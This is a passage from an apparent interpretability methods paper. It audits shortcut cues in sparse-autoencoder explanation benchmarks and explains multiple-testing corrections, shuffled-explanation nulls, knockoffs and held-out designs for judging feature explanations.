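The format of a test item can give away the answer, even with separate passages and good near misses. Chen examined public test sets with explanation-free rules. These rules use only facts about how software built an item, such as which tokens are marked and where they are, and ignore the words of the passage. Researchers had already used a similar check on benchmarks of logical inference, where a classifier could do well when given only the conclusion.

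The main test set came from Neuronpedia, which stores the results of fuzzing runs. Chen took 500 random features from a GPT-2 dictionary, along with 1,001 runs by language-model scorers. A run usually has 20 activating passages of 17 tokens each and five non-activating ones.

Non-activating passages usually have more marks because the software counts tokens in two ways. In an activating passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. For non-activating passages, it counts the tokens with any activation in each activating passage, averages those counts, rounds up, and marks that many tokens. Suppose four tokens in every activating passage for feature 812 have activations of 10, 4, 2 and 1. Only two reach the cutoff of 3, so activating passages get two marks and non-activating ones get four. In the GPT-2 runs, activating passages averaged 1.9 marks and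 non-activating ones averaged 3.6.

A rule that answers "yes" unless a passage has the same number of marks as the run's non-activating passages reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language-model scorers averaged 0.838 on the same runs. On 27 runs for a Gemma model, the rule reached 0.981 and the scorers averaged 0.794. This is a kind of double dipping, because the software decides how to mark each passage using the same activations that determine the right answers.

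The comparison favors the rule because the rule uses n, which the software computes from activations that scorers don't see. Chen therefore tried three rules that use only visible marks. Two did well, and Chen tested them unchanged on 500 more features under a preregistered plan.

| Answer "yes" if | First 500 features | 500 held-out features | 27 Gemma runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage has fewer marks than the largest number in the run | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.837 |
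| The marks form one unbroken span | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.730 |
| The number of marks differs from the most common number in the run | 0.173 | Not tested | 0.442 |
| Language-model scorers, for comparison | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.794 |

The rule based on the most common number failed because four fifths of the items are activating passages, so the most common number usually belongs to those passages. The two frozen rules scored only 0.003 and 0.011 lower on the held-out features, so luck contributed little to their first results. However, those features came from the same dictionary, and neither rule clearly beat the scorers on the Gemma runs. The rule based on the largest number also uses all 25 items at once, while the scoring software shows a language model five at a time.

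Neuronpedia stores the scorers' answers but not the marks, so all of these results depend on reconstructed marks. Chen checked the reconstruction by applying a fixed version of the scoring software to 2,030 runs. The software's marks matched the reconstructed marks on all 50,699 items, and its item order matched that of the stored runs. The version Neuronpedia originally used is unknown, but the matching order makes a serious error unlikely.

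### Centred passages and ordered files

Neuronpedia cuts its 17-token GPT-2 passages around the strongest activation, so 91.3% of activating passages peak on the ninth token. In simulation, a rule that predicts 1 for that token and 0 for all others reached an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations. If only centre tokens ever activate, Chen's formula for the correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}} ,$$

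where π is the share of tokens at the centre of a passage and κ is the standard deviation of the centre activations divided by their mean. With 20 equally strong activating passages and five inactive ones, π is 1/17, κ is 0.5, and r is 0.89. Real scores are lower partly because neighbouring tokens also activate.

The centre is also a cue in fuzzing. A rule that answers "yes" when the centre token is marked scored 0.979. Part of this score came from a fixed random seed, which made the software mark the same positions in non-activating passages every time and almost always miss the centre. With truly random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the scorers on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. On the Gemma runs, where passages are 127 tokens long and can peak anywhere, the rule scored 0.552.

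Delphi no longer centres passages by default, but its current version always marks the token at index 24 of a non-activating passage. Only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark there, so a rule that checks only this position scored 0.978. SAEBench centres its passages, but it uses detection, which shows no marks, so the mark rules cannot be applied.

OpenAI's test sets contain a different cue, the order of the passages. For each neuron, the published file lists the five top-activating passages before the random ones. Chen sampled 400 neurons and predicted 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 elsewhere. The average correlation was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, although GPT-4 never saw the order of the file. Most of OpenAI's explanations were poor, so 0.160 is an easy score to beat, and the comparison has little bearing on the few neurons that scored above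 0.8.

### Whether scorers used the cues

A scorer may not use a shortcut that is available to it. Chen tested this most directly by changing only the marks. Each non-activating passage received the marks of an activating passage of the same length, after which the count rule scored 0.499 and the centre rule 0.494. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the same model as one of the stored scorers, had scored 0.861 with the original marks. With the new marks, its score changed by -0.001 (95% interval -0.005 to 0.003). If Llama had relied on the number or position of the marks, its score should have dropped.

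Chen couldn't repeat this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other main scorer, because its provider had shut it down. A Gemma model used in its place scored 0.028 higher without the cues, although a quarter of its replies were unusable. If the Gemma model had been relying on the cues, removing them should have lowered its score.

The stored answers give some evidence that Gemini relied partly on the position of the marks. It accepted activating passages without a centre mark 24 percentage points less often than centre-marked passages from the same run. Passages without a centre mark might be harder to judge, but for Llama the difference on the same items was only 4 points and could be chance. Neither scorer was less likely to accept activating passages that had the number of marks typical of non-activating ones, so there is no sign that either used the count, the most striking cue in the audit.

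Chen also used Jev, the scorer from the split-half test, to compare Neuronpedia's stored passages with new ones cut at random positions. Jev's average simulation score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, and 44 of 49 features scored lower on the new passages. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the centre cue, because the new passages were also longer and included a larger share of non-activating text. To separate length from centring, Chen cut the same activating occurrences in four ways for 43 features.

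| Position of the peak | 17 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Centred | 0.462 | 0.380 |
| Random | 0.471 | 0.385 |

Shortening the passages raised the score by 0.084. Centring them lowered it by 0.006, so the centre cue did not help Jev. Length accounted for part of the difference between the stored and new passages, and composition may account for some of the rest.

A cue could still distort which features score best, and Chen planned a test of this in advance. Chen would conclude that it did if Jev's scores on the stored passages agreed more closely with the centre rule's scores than with Jev's own scores on the new passages, by more than chance. The rank correlation was 0.51 with the centre rule's scores and 0.73 with Jev's scores on the new passages, so the test did not show harm. The stored scores partly tracked how the passages were cropped, but this could also happen if sharply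 defined features are easier to explain.

It is not known how much harm the test could have detected. In artificial rankings, it detected harm reliably only when cropping had a weight of at least 0.7 in the score. When Chen planted an extra centre cue in real passages, the test never detected harm in 600 simulated draws, but the cue raised scores while barely changing the ranking, so there was little harm to detect. Because the test requires cropping to predict the ranking better than clean scores do, it would probably miss moderate distortions.

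Comparisons between dictionaries are also unsettled. The count rule's score varied by 0.044 across five dictionaries (from 0.925 to 0.969), more than the published gaps between some SAEs. Chen could test only one pair with a published fuzzing gap. The larger dictionary had scored 0.03 higher in the published results, but the count rule scored 0.028 lower on it than on the smaller one, so a scorer that used the count would have made the published gap smaller. Removing the cues changed the gap between Llama's scores by only 0.004. However, Llama had not reproduced the larger dictionary's lead even before the cues were removed, so this result can't confirm the published order.

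Scorers that learn from such data may be at greater risk than ready-made models. Chen trained a small model on stored passages to predict which tokens activate, and it scored 0.526 on new features. A copy trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. The copy could still read the passages, so not all of its score came from position. When Chen blanked out the explanations, the full model kept 12% of its score, well below the 50% that Chen had set as the criterion for a shortcut. But its score fell by 63% on the new passages, compared with 31% for Jev. A team that trains its own simulator, as Choi and colleagues did, should therefore test it on passages built differently.

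### Four checks on scoring data

Chen recommends four checks:

- draw the marks in non-activating passages from the same distribution as those in activating passages
- cut passages at random positions, and compute activations with the marker that opens a text in place
- report how much of a simulation score comes from predictions within passages
- report the best explanation-free rule beside every score.

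Drawing marks from the same distribution makes it impossible for a rule that uses only marks to beat guessing on average. Let q₊ be the probability that such a rule answers "yes" to an activating passage, and q₋ the probability for a non-activating one. Its balanced accuracy is

$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(q_+ + 1 - q_-\right) .$$

If both kinds of passage have the same distribution of marks, the rule must answer "yes" equally often to both. Then q₊ equals q₋, and the balanced accuracy is exactly one half. Otherwise, no such rule can exceed

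$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\right) ,$$

where P₊ and P₋ are the two distributions of marks. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

Marks can reveal which passages are activating even when activating and non-activating passages have the same average number of marks. Suppose half the activating passages have one mark and half have three, while every non-activating passage has two. TV is then 1, and a rule that answers "no" only to passages with two marks is always right. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder task, the passage that doesn't belong gets the average number of marks, rounded down. Chen didn't test that task, so how much the marks help there is unknown.

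Random cutting removes the position cue. On Chen's new passages, the centre rule's correlation fell to 0.003. Joining four stored passages only moves the cue, because the peaks then lie at the centres of the four pieces. A rule that predicted peaks there scored 0.496, slightly more than Jev's 0.476. Without the opening marker, GPT-2 produces an abnormally large activation on the first real token. The median correlation between Chen's activations and Neuronpedia's was 0.082 without the marker and 0.978 with it.

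The check on simulation scores separates two skills. A scorer can recognise which passages activate a feature strongly overall, or it can find the right tokens within a passage. Chen splits the correlation into these parts:

$$r = \eta\,\hat{\eta}\; r_b + \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat{\eta}^2)}\; r_w .$$

Here r_w is the correlation after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the passage averages. η² is the share of the variance in true activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. Predictions that tell passages apart deserve credit, since a good explanation should say where a feature activates. But a single total score can hide poor prediction of token activations within a passage. On OpenAI's 400 neurons, Jev beat GPT-4 by 0.037, and 0.027 of that lead came from differences between passages.

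A team that reports the best explanation-free rule should fix its list of rules before scoring, because searching through many rules and keeping the best would inflate the baseline, just as searching through dictionaries inflates a rate. Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats every rule on the list and the score from a shuffled explanation does not. The shuffled explanation is needed because the rules ignore the words, but a scorer might use them, for example by noticing that randomly placed marks fall on unlikely tokens. Jev averaged 0.331 on the new passages with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so a scorer can meet this standard.

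A score can also fail the standard even if it did not depend on the marks. Llama scored 0.861 on the original Neuronpedia items, below the count rule's 0.969, but did equally well once the marks no longer helped. Readers given only the 0.861 and the original items could not have told whether Llama had used the explanation or the marks.

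## Testing thousands of features at once

In Chen's comparison with shuffled explanations, the real explanations of 49 features helped the scorer on average, but some could still have been useless. A claim about every feature in a dictionary requires a test of every feature, and thousands of tests produce many false findings even if each test is sound.

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive in 5% of cases where there is no effect. If a researcher tests 32,000 features at p < 0.05 and none of them has the property in question, about 1,600 will still pass. The active voxels in the dead salmon were false positives of the same kind.

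The problem remains when some features do have the property. Suppose 2,000 of the 32,000 have it and the test detects 80% of them. The researcher finds 1,600 real cases and 1,500 false positives, which are 5% of the other 30,000. Nearly half the list is wrong, although every feature on it has a p-value below 0.05.

### Two error rates

Let R be the number of features that a researcher declares to have the property, and V the number of those that don't. Statisticians control one of two quantities:

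$$\text{family-wise error rate} = P(V \ge 1), \qquad \text{false discovery rate} = E\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right] .$$

The family-wise error rate is the chance of making at least one false finding in a set, or family, of tests. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of findings that are false. If no feature has the property, every finding is false and the two rates are equal.

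A researcher who builds an argument on three features should control the family-wise error rate, because one mistake could ruin the argument. Someone who wants a long list of candidates for further study can accept an FDR of 5%, which means about 50 false entries in a list of 1,000. The 5% is an average over repetitions of the whole study, so any particular list may have a higher or lower share of false entries.

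### Ten p-values

Suppose a researcher tests ten features and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. Seven of them are below 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Declared by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Both |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 | Both |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.015 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
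| 5 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.025 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 6 | 0.042 | 0.005 | 0.030 | Neither |
| 7 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.035 | Neither |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.040 | Neither |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.005 | 0.045 | Neither |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.005 | 0.050 | Neither |

The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests. Only two p-values are below 0.005, so the researcher declares two features significant.

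The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the FDR by comparing the p-value at each rank k with a limit of 0.05 × k/10. The researcher starts at the bottom of the table and moves up until a p-value is within its limit. This happens at rank 5, where 0.021 is below 0.025, so the researcher declares the features at ranks 1 to 5 significant. The third feature is included even though its p-value of 0.016 is above its own limit of 0.015.

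These limits come from the expected number of false findings. If the researcher tests ten features and declares every one with a p-value of t or less a finding, there should be at most 10 × t false findings on average. With t = 0.021, that is 0.21 false findings among five, or 4.2%. Including features down to rank 7 would give 0.45 among seven, or 6.4%, which is too high.

Holm's method is a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni. It divides 0.05 by 10 for the smallest p-value, by 9 for the next, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Here it also declares two features significant. Chen applied it to the 19 p-values in the paper's main text, and three results, with p-values of 0.0094, 0.014 and 0.044, were no longer significant. One of them was the Jev scorer's lead over a predictor that was given each passage's true average activation.

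### When features depend on each other

The features of one dictionary are not independent tests. Researchers score them on overlapping text, and many features are close relatives of each other.

Bonferroni works under any kind of dependence because the chance that at least one of m tests gives a false finding is never more than the sum of their individual chances, which is m × 0.05/m = 0.05. But it is less sensitive than it could be when features duplicate one another. If 32,000 features consisted of 1,600 groups of 20 exact copies, a p-value threshold 20 times looser would be enough.

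Benjamini-Hochberg controls the FDR when the tests are independent, and also under some forms of positive dependence, where a low p-value for one feature makes low p-values for others more likely. SAE features may violate this condition, because some designs allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once, so one feature's activation can keep another inactive. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli controls the FDR under any form of dependence by dividing the limits by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m. This sum is 2.9 for ten tests and about 11 for 32,000. In the example above, only the first feature would meet the stricter limits.

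Dependence also makes false findings tend to occur together. If all 32,000 features were identical and lacked the property, an uncorrected test would flag none of them 95% of the time and all of them the other 5%. The number of false findings would still average 1,600.

Shuffling handles dependence between features more efficiently. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared the average activations of a dictionary's features between two groups of inputs. The largest difference was 31.55. The researchers then shuffled the group labels 200 times and recorded the largest difference in the dictionary each time. These maxima averaged 1.43, and none reached 31.55, so p is below 0.005 for the whole family of tests. Every shuffle preserves the relations between features, so researchers don't have to guess how many independent tests the dictionary amounts to.

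The largest difference, 31.55, did not belong to the feature that ranked first on the researchers' combined measure. The top-ranked feature's difference was 11.87, though a reader could easily have credited it with the 31.55. The 11.87 also seems too large to be a chance maximum, since the printed 95% interval for the shuffled maxima ends at 3.34.

### A p-value for an explanation

To test whether an explanation fits a feature, a researcher needs a null hypothesis that sets the expected score for a useless explanation. A good one is that the explanation helps the scorer no more than an explanation written for some other feature. This is often better than assuming a score of 0.5 from random guessing, because always answering "no" can score higher, as it does on Karvonen and colleagues' test.

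The researcher scores the explanation of feature 812, the hypothetical feature for delays, on fresh passages and gets 0.83. The researcher then draws 99 explanations at random from other features, scores each on the same passages, and counts how many reach 0.83. If two do, the p-value is (1 + 2)/(1 + 99) = 0.03. Any clue in the passages that makes explanations unnecessary raises all 100 scores equally, so it can't produce a low p-value.

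The method assumes that if the null hypothesis is true, the real pairing is statistically indistinguishable from a shuffled one. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) states this assumption for a similar test of whether two networks represent data alike. Two common practices violate it for explanations. The real explanation has an advantage over the shuffled ones if the explainer saw some of the test passages. It also has an advantage if the researcher scored five explanations on the test passages and kept the best, unless each shuffled score is also the best of five.

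A low p-value also shows only that an explanation is better than a random one. Most of the 99 other explanations will be about unrelated topics such as cooking, law or punctuation, so "Transport" would probably beat nearly all of them on passages about late trains, even though it misses what the feature represents. Drawing the 99 explanations from features on related topics would make the test harder and more informative.

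Different nulls therefore test different explanations. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), on claims about how language models explain themselves, used two. One replaced a fitted direction with a random direction of typical activation geometry, to test whether any such direction would have the same effect. The other shuffled the labels and refitted the direction, to test whether the fitting procedure alone could produce the effect. The researchers also checked that shuffling did not leave the null with less usable training data, which would make the real result look better than it is.

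With thousands of features, the number of shuffles becomes a practical problem. With 99 shuffles, no p-value can be below 0.01. A Bonferroni correction for 32,000 features requires p-values below 0.0000016, which would take about 640,000 shuffles per feature. Benjamini-Hochberg is less demanding because its p-value threshold rises with the number of significant features. With 99 shuffles, features can be significant only if at least 6,400 of them reach the minimum p-value, and 999 shuffles lower that number to 640. Even 99 shuffles per feature require about 3.2 million scorings for the whole dictionary.

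### A score of 0.8 is not a significance test

Unlike a fixed threshold such as 0.8, a significance test checks whether a score is higher than a useless explanation would get, and the result depends on the number of test items.

Paulo and Belrose scored the features of two dictionaries, each with 32,768 features, on 100 active and 100 inactive passages per feature. A quarter of the scores were above 0.8 and a quarter were below 0.62. A scorer that guessed on every passage would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.035, so even a score of 0.62 has a p-value of about 0.0003. At least three quarters of the features would therefore pass a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, but only a quarter score above 0.8. The stricter Bonferroni correction would require a score of about 0.67.

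A score of 0.8 on a short test can be weak evidence that an explanation is correct. Suppose a scorer given an irrelevant explanation answers "yes" to 10% of passages. On Karvonen and colleagues' 14 passages, it would get 12 or more right about 2% of the time. If 1,000 features all had irrelevant explanations, about 20 would score above 0.8.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of protein structure, uses separate criteria for whether a feature beats chance and whether it is interpretable. The judge had to pick the odd passage out of five, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20. The released code flags features that beat guessing at p < 0.05, and 61 of 141 did. If none of the 141 were better than chance, about seven would have been flagged, so most of the 61 probably are better than chance. Calling a feature interpretable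 required a higher accuracy, 0.5. On the shortest test, with 24 trials, that corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001, which doesn't meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00035 for 141 features. On a test of median length, with 42 trials, the same accuracy would meet it easily.

Correcting for multiple tests changes the number of features that are credibly better than chance, but it doesn't change the share scoring above 0.8, which still includes features that noise lifted over the threshold. A researcher who wants a corrected list of features above 0.8 has to test the null hypothesis that the true score is at most 0.8. In the earlier hypothetical dictionary, where noise had a standard deviation of 0.10, about 22 of 250 features appeared to pass at 0.80. The highest-scoring feature would score about 0.96, which gives a p-value of about 0.05 under the new null hypothesis. No feature would survive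 the correction, which is the right result because almost no true score in this dictionary is that high.

### Knockoffs

Shuffling breaks the link between a feature and its explanation, or between inputs and their labels. Model-X knockoffs instead compare each feature with a synthetic copy of it. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used knockoffs to find the features of Pythia-70M that carry information about whether a film review is positive or negative.

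The copies must have two properties. Swapping any feature with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged, and the copies must be made without the labels. The researcher then fits one classifier to originals and copies together. Each feature's statistic is the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j| .$$

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, it and its copy are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless features have W above t. Let A(t) be the number of features with W of at least t, and B(t) the number with W of −t or lower. For a target FDR of q, the researcher picks the smallest t for which

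$$\frac{1 + B(t)}{A(t)} \le q .$$

Using 4,096 labelled sentences, Enkhbayar tested the 512 features with the highest average activation out of 32,768 in one layer, with q set to 0.1. The procedure kept 129 of them, with t at 0.158. With that many kept, the target allows at most 11 copies to exceed their originals by t or more.

Enkhbayar apparently chose the 512 features using the same sentences as the test, since the paper describes no separate set. This is less serious than it sounds, because the ranking used only activations and so could not favour features that matched the labels by luck. However, the 512 are the most active 1.6% of the dictionary, so the reported share of about 25% may not hold for the rest.

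A bigger concern is that Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution with the same estimated means and covariances as the features. SAE features are zero wherever they are inactive, and one of the ten strongest findings was active on only 5% of inputs. A normally distributed copy is almost never exactly zero, so swapping it with the original would be easy to detect, and the guarantee no longer strictly applies. Enkhbayar acknowledges the normal approximation in the abstract but later writes that the method makes no assumption about normality. The actual FDR could be above or below 10%. One could check this by creating artificial labels from a few known features and counting how many others the procedure selects.

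Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations, but this doesn't follow from the results. The procedure tests whether a feature adds information beyond the other 511, so two features that both track praise can make each other redundant. It can also miss weak but real features. Similarly, the paper treats features whose copies beat them by a wide margin as misleading patterns, but some copies are expected to win by chance.

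The 129 features are a reasonable list of candidates for sentiment, but they still need to be tested on other reviews. The study did not score explanations, so it provides no direct evidence about interpretability rates. It also does not separate what Pythia learned from information carried over from the input text, and random copies of BERT also preserved information about sentiment.

### Whether significant features matter when someone changes them

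People often select features to change a model's behaviour, either by adding a feature's direction to the activations (steering) or by setting the feature to zero (ablation). In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether features that stand out statistically also have large effects on behaviour.

They used one SAE each for GPT-2, two Gemma models and a Llama model, and tested eleven tasks such as naming capitals, completing antonyms and adding numbers. They randomly split the prompts into 7,063 for selection and 1,755 for evaluation. On the selection prompts, they computed a statistical importance score, which measured how well each feature's activation predicted the probability of the correct answer. Applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5% within each task left 799 feature-task pairs.

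In 28 combinations of model and task, at least two features passed. Guo and colleagues steered with each of these features and checked whether the one with the highest importance score also had the largest effect for its size. It did in 4 of the 28 combinations, and picking at random would have succeeded in 3.31 on average.

A measure based on gradients did much better. For a change Δ to the activations H, it estimates the average effect on the output F as

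$$\alpha = E\left[\Delta(H)^{\top} \nabla F(H)\right] .$$

The gradient picked the right feature in all 28 cases when the steering was weak. This result follows almost by definition, since a gradient is the effect of a very small change, and Guo and colleagues computed the gradient and the steering effects on the same prompts. With steering as strong as the feature's highest observed activation, the gradient picked the right feature 16 times and the importance score 3 times. At five times that strength, the counts were 5 and 2.

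This comparison shows that the strength of the evidence was a poor guide to the size of the effect. It provides little evidence about whether passing the correction is useful, because all the candidates had already passed it. In a more informative experiment, Guo and colleagues ablated sets of up to ten features on held-out prompts and measured the change in the log-probability of the answer, in standard deviations. The table gives the average effects implied by the differences they reported.

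| Features chosen by | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the output | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Importance score | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Gradients | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 0.31 |

The importance score beat simple correlation in three of the four models, although it also had more prompts to select from. Gradients did best in three models, but the interval for their lead over the importance score included zero after allowing for variation between tasks. So features that score well on activations can matter under intervention, and the better statistical method found more of them.

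Guo and colleagues also prove that no statistic computed from observed activations and outputs can settle the matter in general. Suppose two prompts have activations x₁ and x₂, and v is a direction at right angles to the difference between them. Then

$$F_t(x) = F(x) + t\, v^{\top}(x - x_1)$$

gives the same outputs as F on both prompts for any t. Steering along v would reveal the difference, because it changes the two outputs by different amounts. The argument applies strictly only to directions in which the observed activations never vary. In the evaluation, this was nearly the whole of a typical steering change, partly because Guo and colleagues analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven.

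Guo and colleagues open with an example that readers should not take as typical. Gemma gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature with the highest importance score raised this to 0.353, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers say they wrote the rule for choosing the example after seeing the overall results, that the rule required a case in which gradients did better, and that only one case qualified.

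*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested labels instead of rankings. The researchers trained SAEs on two Pythia models and labelled each feature with the next word that was most over-represented where the feature activated. None of the 16 artificial null features reached the required fourfold over-representation. On separate text, the researchers then ablated the features with the strongest over-representation and checked whether this hurt predictions of the labelled word more than other predictions. It did for 45% of the 405 features they could evaluate, and for 0.5% of control features with similar activity.

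The second test had no correction for multiple comparisons, but this hardly affects the result, since about ten of the 405 features would pass by chance at the cutoff used and about 180 did. The other 55% may have wrong labels, or other parts of the model may compensate when the feature is removed. Either way, a label that easily passed the null test on activations had less than a 50% chance of being supported by an intervention.

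### Reasoning features

A comparison can be highly statistically significant and still support the wrong description of a feature. Several research groups have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on worked-out reasoning with activations on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of search in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* and then tried to falsify the results.

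The study ranked features by Cohen's d, the difference in average activation between 1,000 texts from a reasoning collection and 1,000 from the Pile, divided by the standard deviation. It kept the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning collection. In the configurations in the main text, the average d of these features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. Chance can't explain values this large. With 1,000 texts on each side, the standard error of d is about 0.045, so the top 100 of 16,384 features with no real difference would average only about 0.13. A typical feature in the study's top 100 would easily remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

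But mathematical solutions differ from web pages in vocabulary and style as well as in reasoning. To separate these differences, Ma and colleagues inserted a few of the words or phrases most associated with each feature into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates, depending on the configuration, became more active, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the main configurations, 23% to 66% of candidates showed large effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

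Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its strongest response to several ways of inserting words. If they used all 1,000 texts, an effect of 0.2 would be more than four times the noise, so trying several ways should have produced few false responses.

For each feature that did not respond, a language model proposed what the feature detected and wrote counterexamples over up to ten rounds. A counterexample was either text without reasoning that strongly activated the feature, or a paraphrase of real reasoning that barely activated it. The researchers analysed 248 features this way and classified none as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

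The zero is less decisive because the same language model searched for counterexamples and judged the features. The main experiments also included no feature known to track reasoning, so nobody knows whether such a feature would have passed. The definition was so strict that a feature that responds mostly to reasoning but also to the word "therefore" would fail. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of contrast, and accept that reasoning might be spread over many features.

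They offer a plausible reason why the search finds cue words. Suppose a reasoning passage always contains a cue of strength 1, while the rest of its content is spread over 100 directions, each with a strength of about 0.1. In an idealised SAE whose sparsity penalty subtracts 0.3 from every activation and sets anything smaller to zero, the cue keeps an activation of 0.7 and almost everything else becomes zero. Real SAE training is more complicated, but this effect would give cue features an advantage in any contrast, however many texts the researchers used.

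### Tests that nobody counted

A correction covers only the tests a researcher includes in it. Suppose a team examines 20 independent dictionaries in which no feature has the property it is looking for, and applies Benjamini-Hochberg correctly within each at the 5% level. There is a 64% chance that at least one dictionary will produce a false finding. If the team reports only that dictionary, readers see a proper correction for 32,000 tests, although the team ran 640,000. This is best-of-K inflation applied to findings instead of rates, and it can also happen across layers, prompts and earlier versions of the experiment.

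The Boltz-1 study shows how researchers can make such choices in good faith. An earlier comparison of stable and unstable features found no difference. The researchers decided that those features were active too often to be interpretable, so they moved to a band of features that were active less often. Their reasoning is sensible and they report the history, but a correction over the 141 features in the final sample does not account for the earlier attempt.

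Deciding when to stop testing based on the results causes a similar problem. As *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains, an ordinary p-value is valid only if the sample size does not depend on the results. A researcher who tests a feature after each of five equal batches of passages, and stops as soon as p is below 0.05, has about a 14% chance of a false finding. Another measure of evidence, the e-value, remains valid no matter when the researcher stops.

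Corrections also assume that each p-value is valid, but dependent texts make p-values too small. Suppose a test uses 200 passages, five from each of 40 articles, and errors within an article have a correlation of 0.25. The variance of the score is then twice what a test for independent passages assumes. With 32,000 useless explanations, Bonferroni should allow 0.05 false findings on average, but here it would allow about 16. Sampling one passage per article avoids this problem, but it does not help with a shift that raises or lowers the scores of all features in the same draw.

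A biased scorer can make every p-value in the family too small. On the Neuronpedia items, a scorer that only counted the marked tokens would have classified nearly every passage correctly without reading an explanation. Almost all features would then pass Benjamini-Hochberg when tested against guessing, but almost none would pass when tested against shuffled explanations, because the scorer would be just as accurate with those.

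## Held-out and preregistered tests

Corrections for multiple testing cover only the choices a researcher counts. Researchers don't need to count their choices if they compute the score on data that influenced none of them, but such data are hard to reserve when a pipeline involves ten choices.

### A design with numbers

Suppose a team has 100,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each. It wants to train five dictionaries of 16,000 features and report the interpretability rate of the best one. It randomly splits the articles into four parts, keeping each article whole.

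| Articles | What the team does with them | Features |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | Trains the five dictionaries | All |
| 5,000 | Shows passages to the explainer | Development, later test |
| 5,000 | Chooses the dictionary, prompts and threshold | Development |
| The same 5,000 | Chooses the best of five explanations per feature | Development, later test |
| 10,000 | Computes one final score per feature | Test |

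The team uses 500 development features from each dictionary to choose the prompts, the dictionary and the threshold. After making these choices, it draws 1,000 test features at random from the rest of the chosen dictionary. The test needs different features because a prompt tuned on the 500 development features may work better on them than on others, and testing the same features on new passages would not remove that advantage.

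Suppose the winning dictionary resembles the hypothetical one used earlier, and the five explanations of each feature are equally good. The winning explanations will average about 0.77 on the articles used to choose them and 0.65 on the final articles. The share of features above 0.80 will fall from about a third to 9%. That is still far above the true share, because the split does not reduce the noise in the scores.

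If the team keeps the scorer prompt that gives the highest scores, it may be choosing a lenient scorer, which will be just as lenient on new text. The team should choose the prompt on other grounds, such as agreement with human judges.

Splitting also makes rare features harder to score. If the explainer needs 40 passages from 5 million tokens, a feature has to activate about once every 125,000 tokens. The team can use activation counts from the training articles to exclude features below that rate before any scoring, and keep the excluded features in the denominator.

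A claim about a training method also needs held-out training runs. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a language model's training, trained networks from three reserved seeds and left those networks unexamined for a later replication.

### Near-duplicates and repeated looks

If two newspapers print the same agency story, random assignment can put one copy among the articles used to choose explanations and the other among those used for the final test. In the example above, luck raised the winning explanations' scores by 0.12 on the passages used to choose them. If a quarter of the final passages are copies of those passages, a quarter of that increase carries over, and the final scores are about 0.03 too high.

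In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) compared a new batch of 206 errors by the model Qwen with their earlier cases and dropped 59 whose matrices matched. The earlier set contained exactly 59 Qwen errors of this type, so the new batch had probably included all of them. Comparing matrix entries finds exact copies, but finding rewritten news stories requires a looser comparison, such as checking for shared runs of words.

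Using the final part more than once also undoes the split. Suppose the team dislikes its result and keeps changing the explainer's prompt until it has scored the final articles five times. If the changes have no effect and the random errors in the five results are independent, the best of the five rates will be about 1.8 percentage points too high with 1,000 features. After the first look, the team is using the final articles to choose a prompt, so it needs new ones for the final test.

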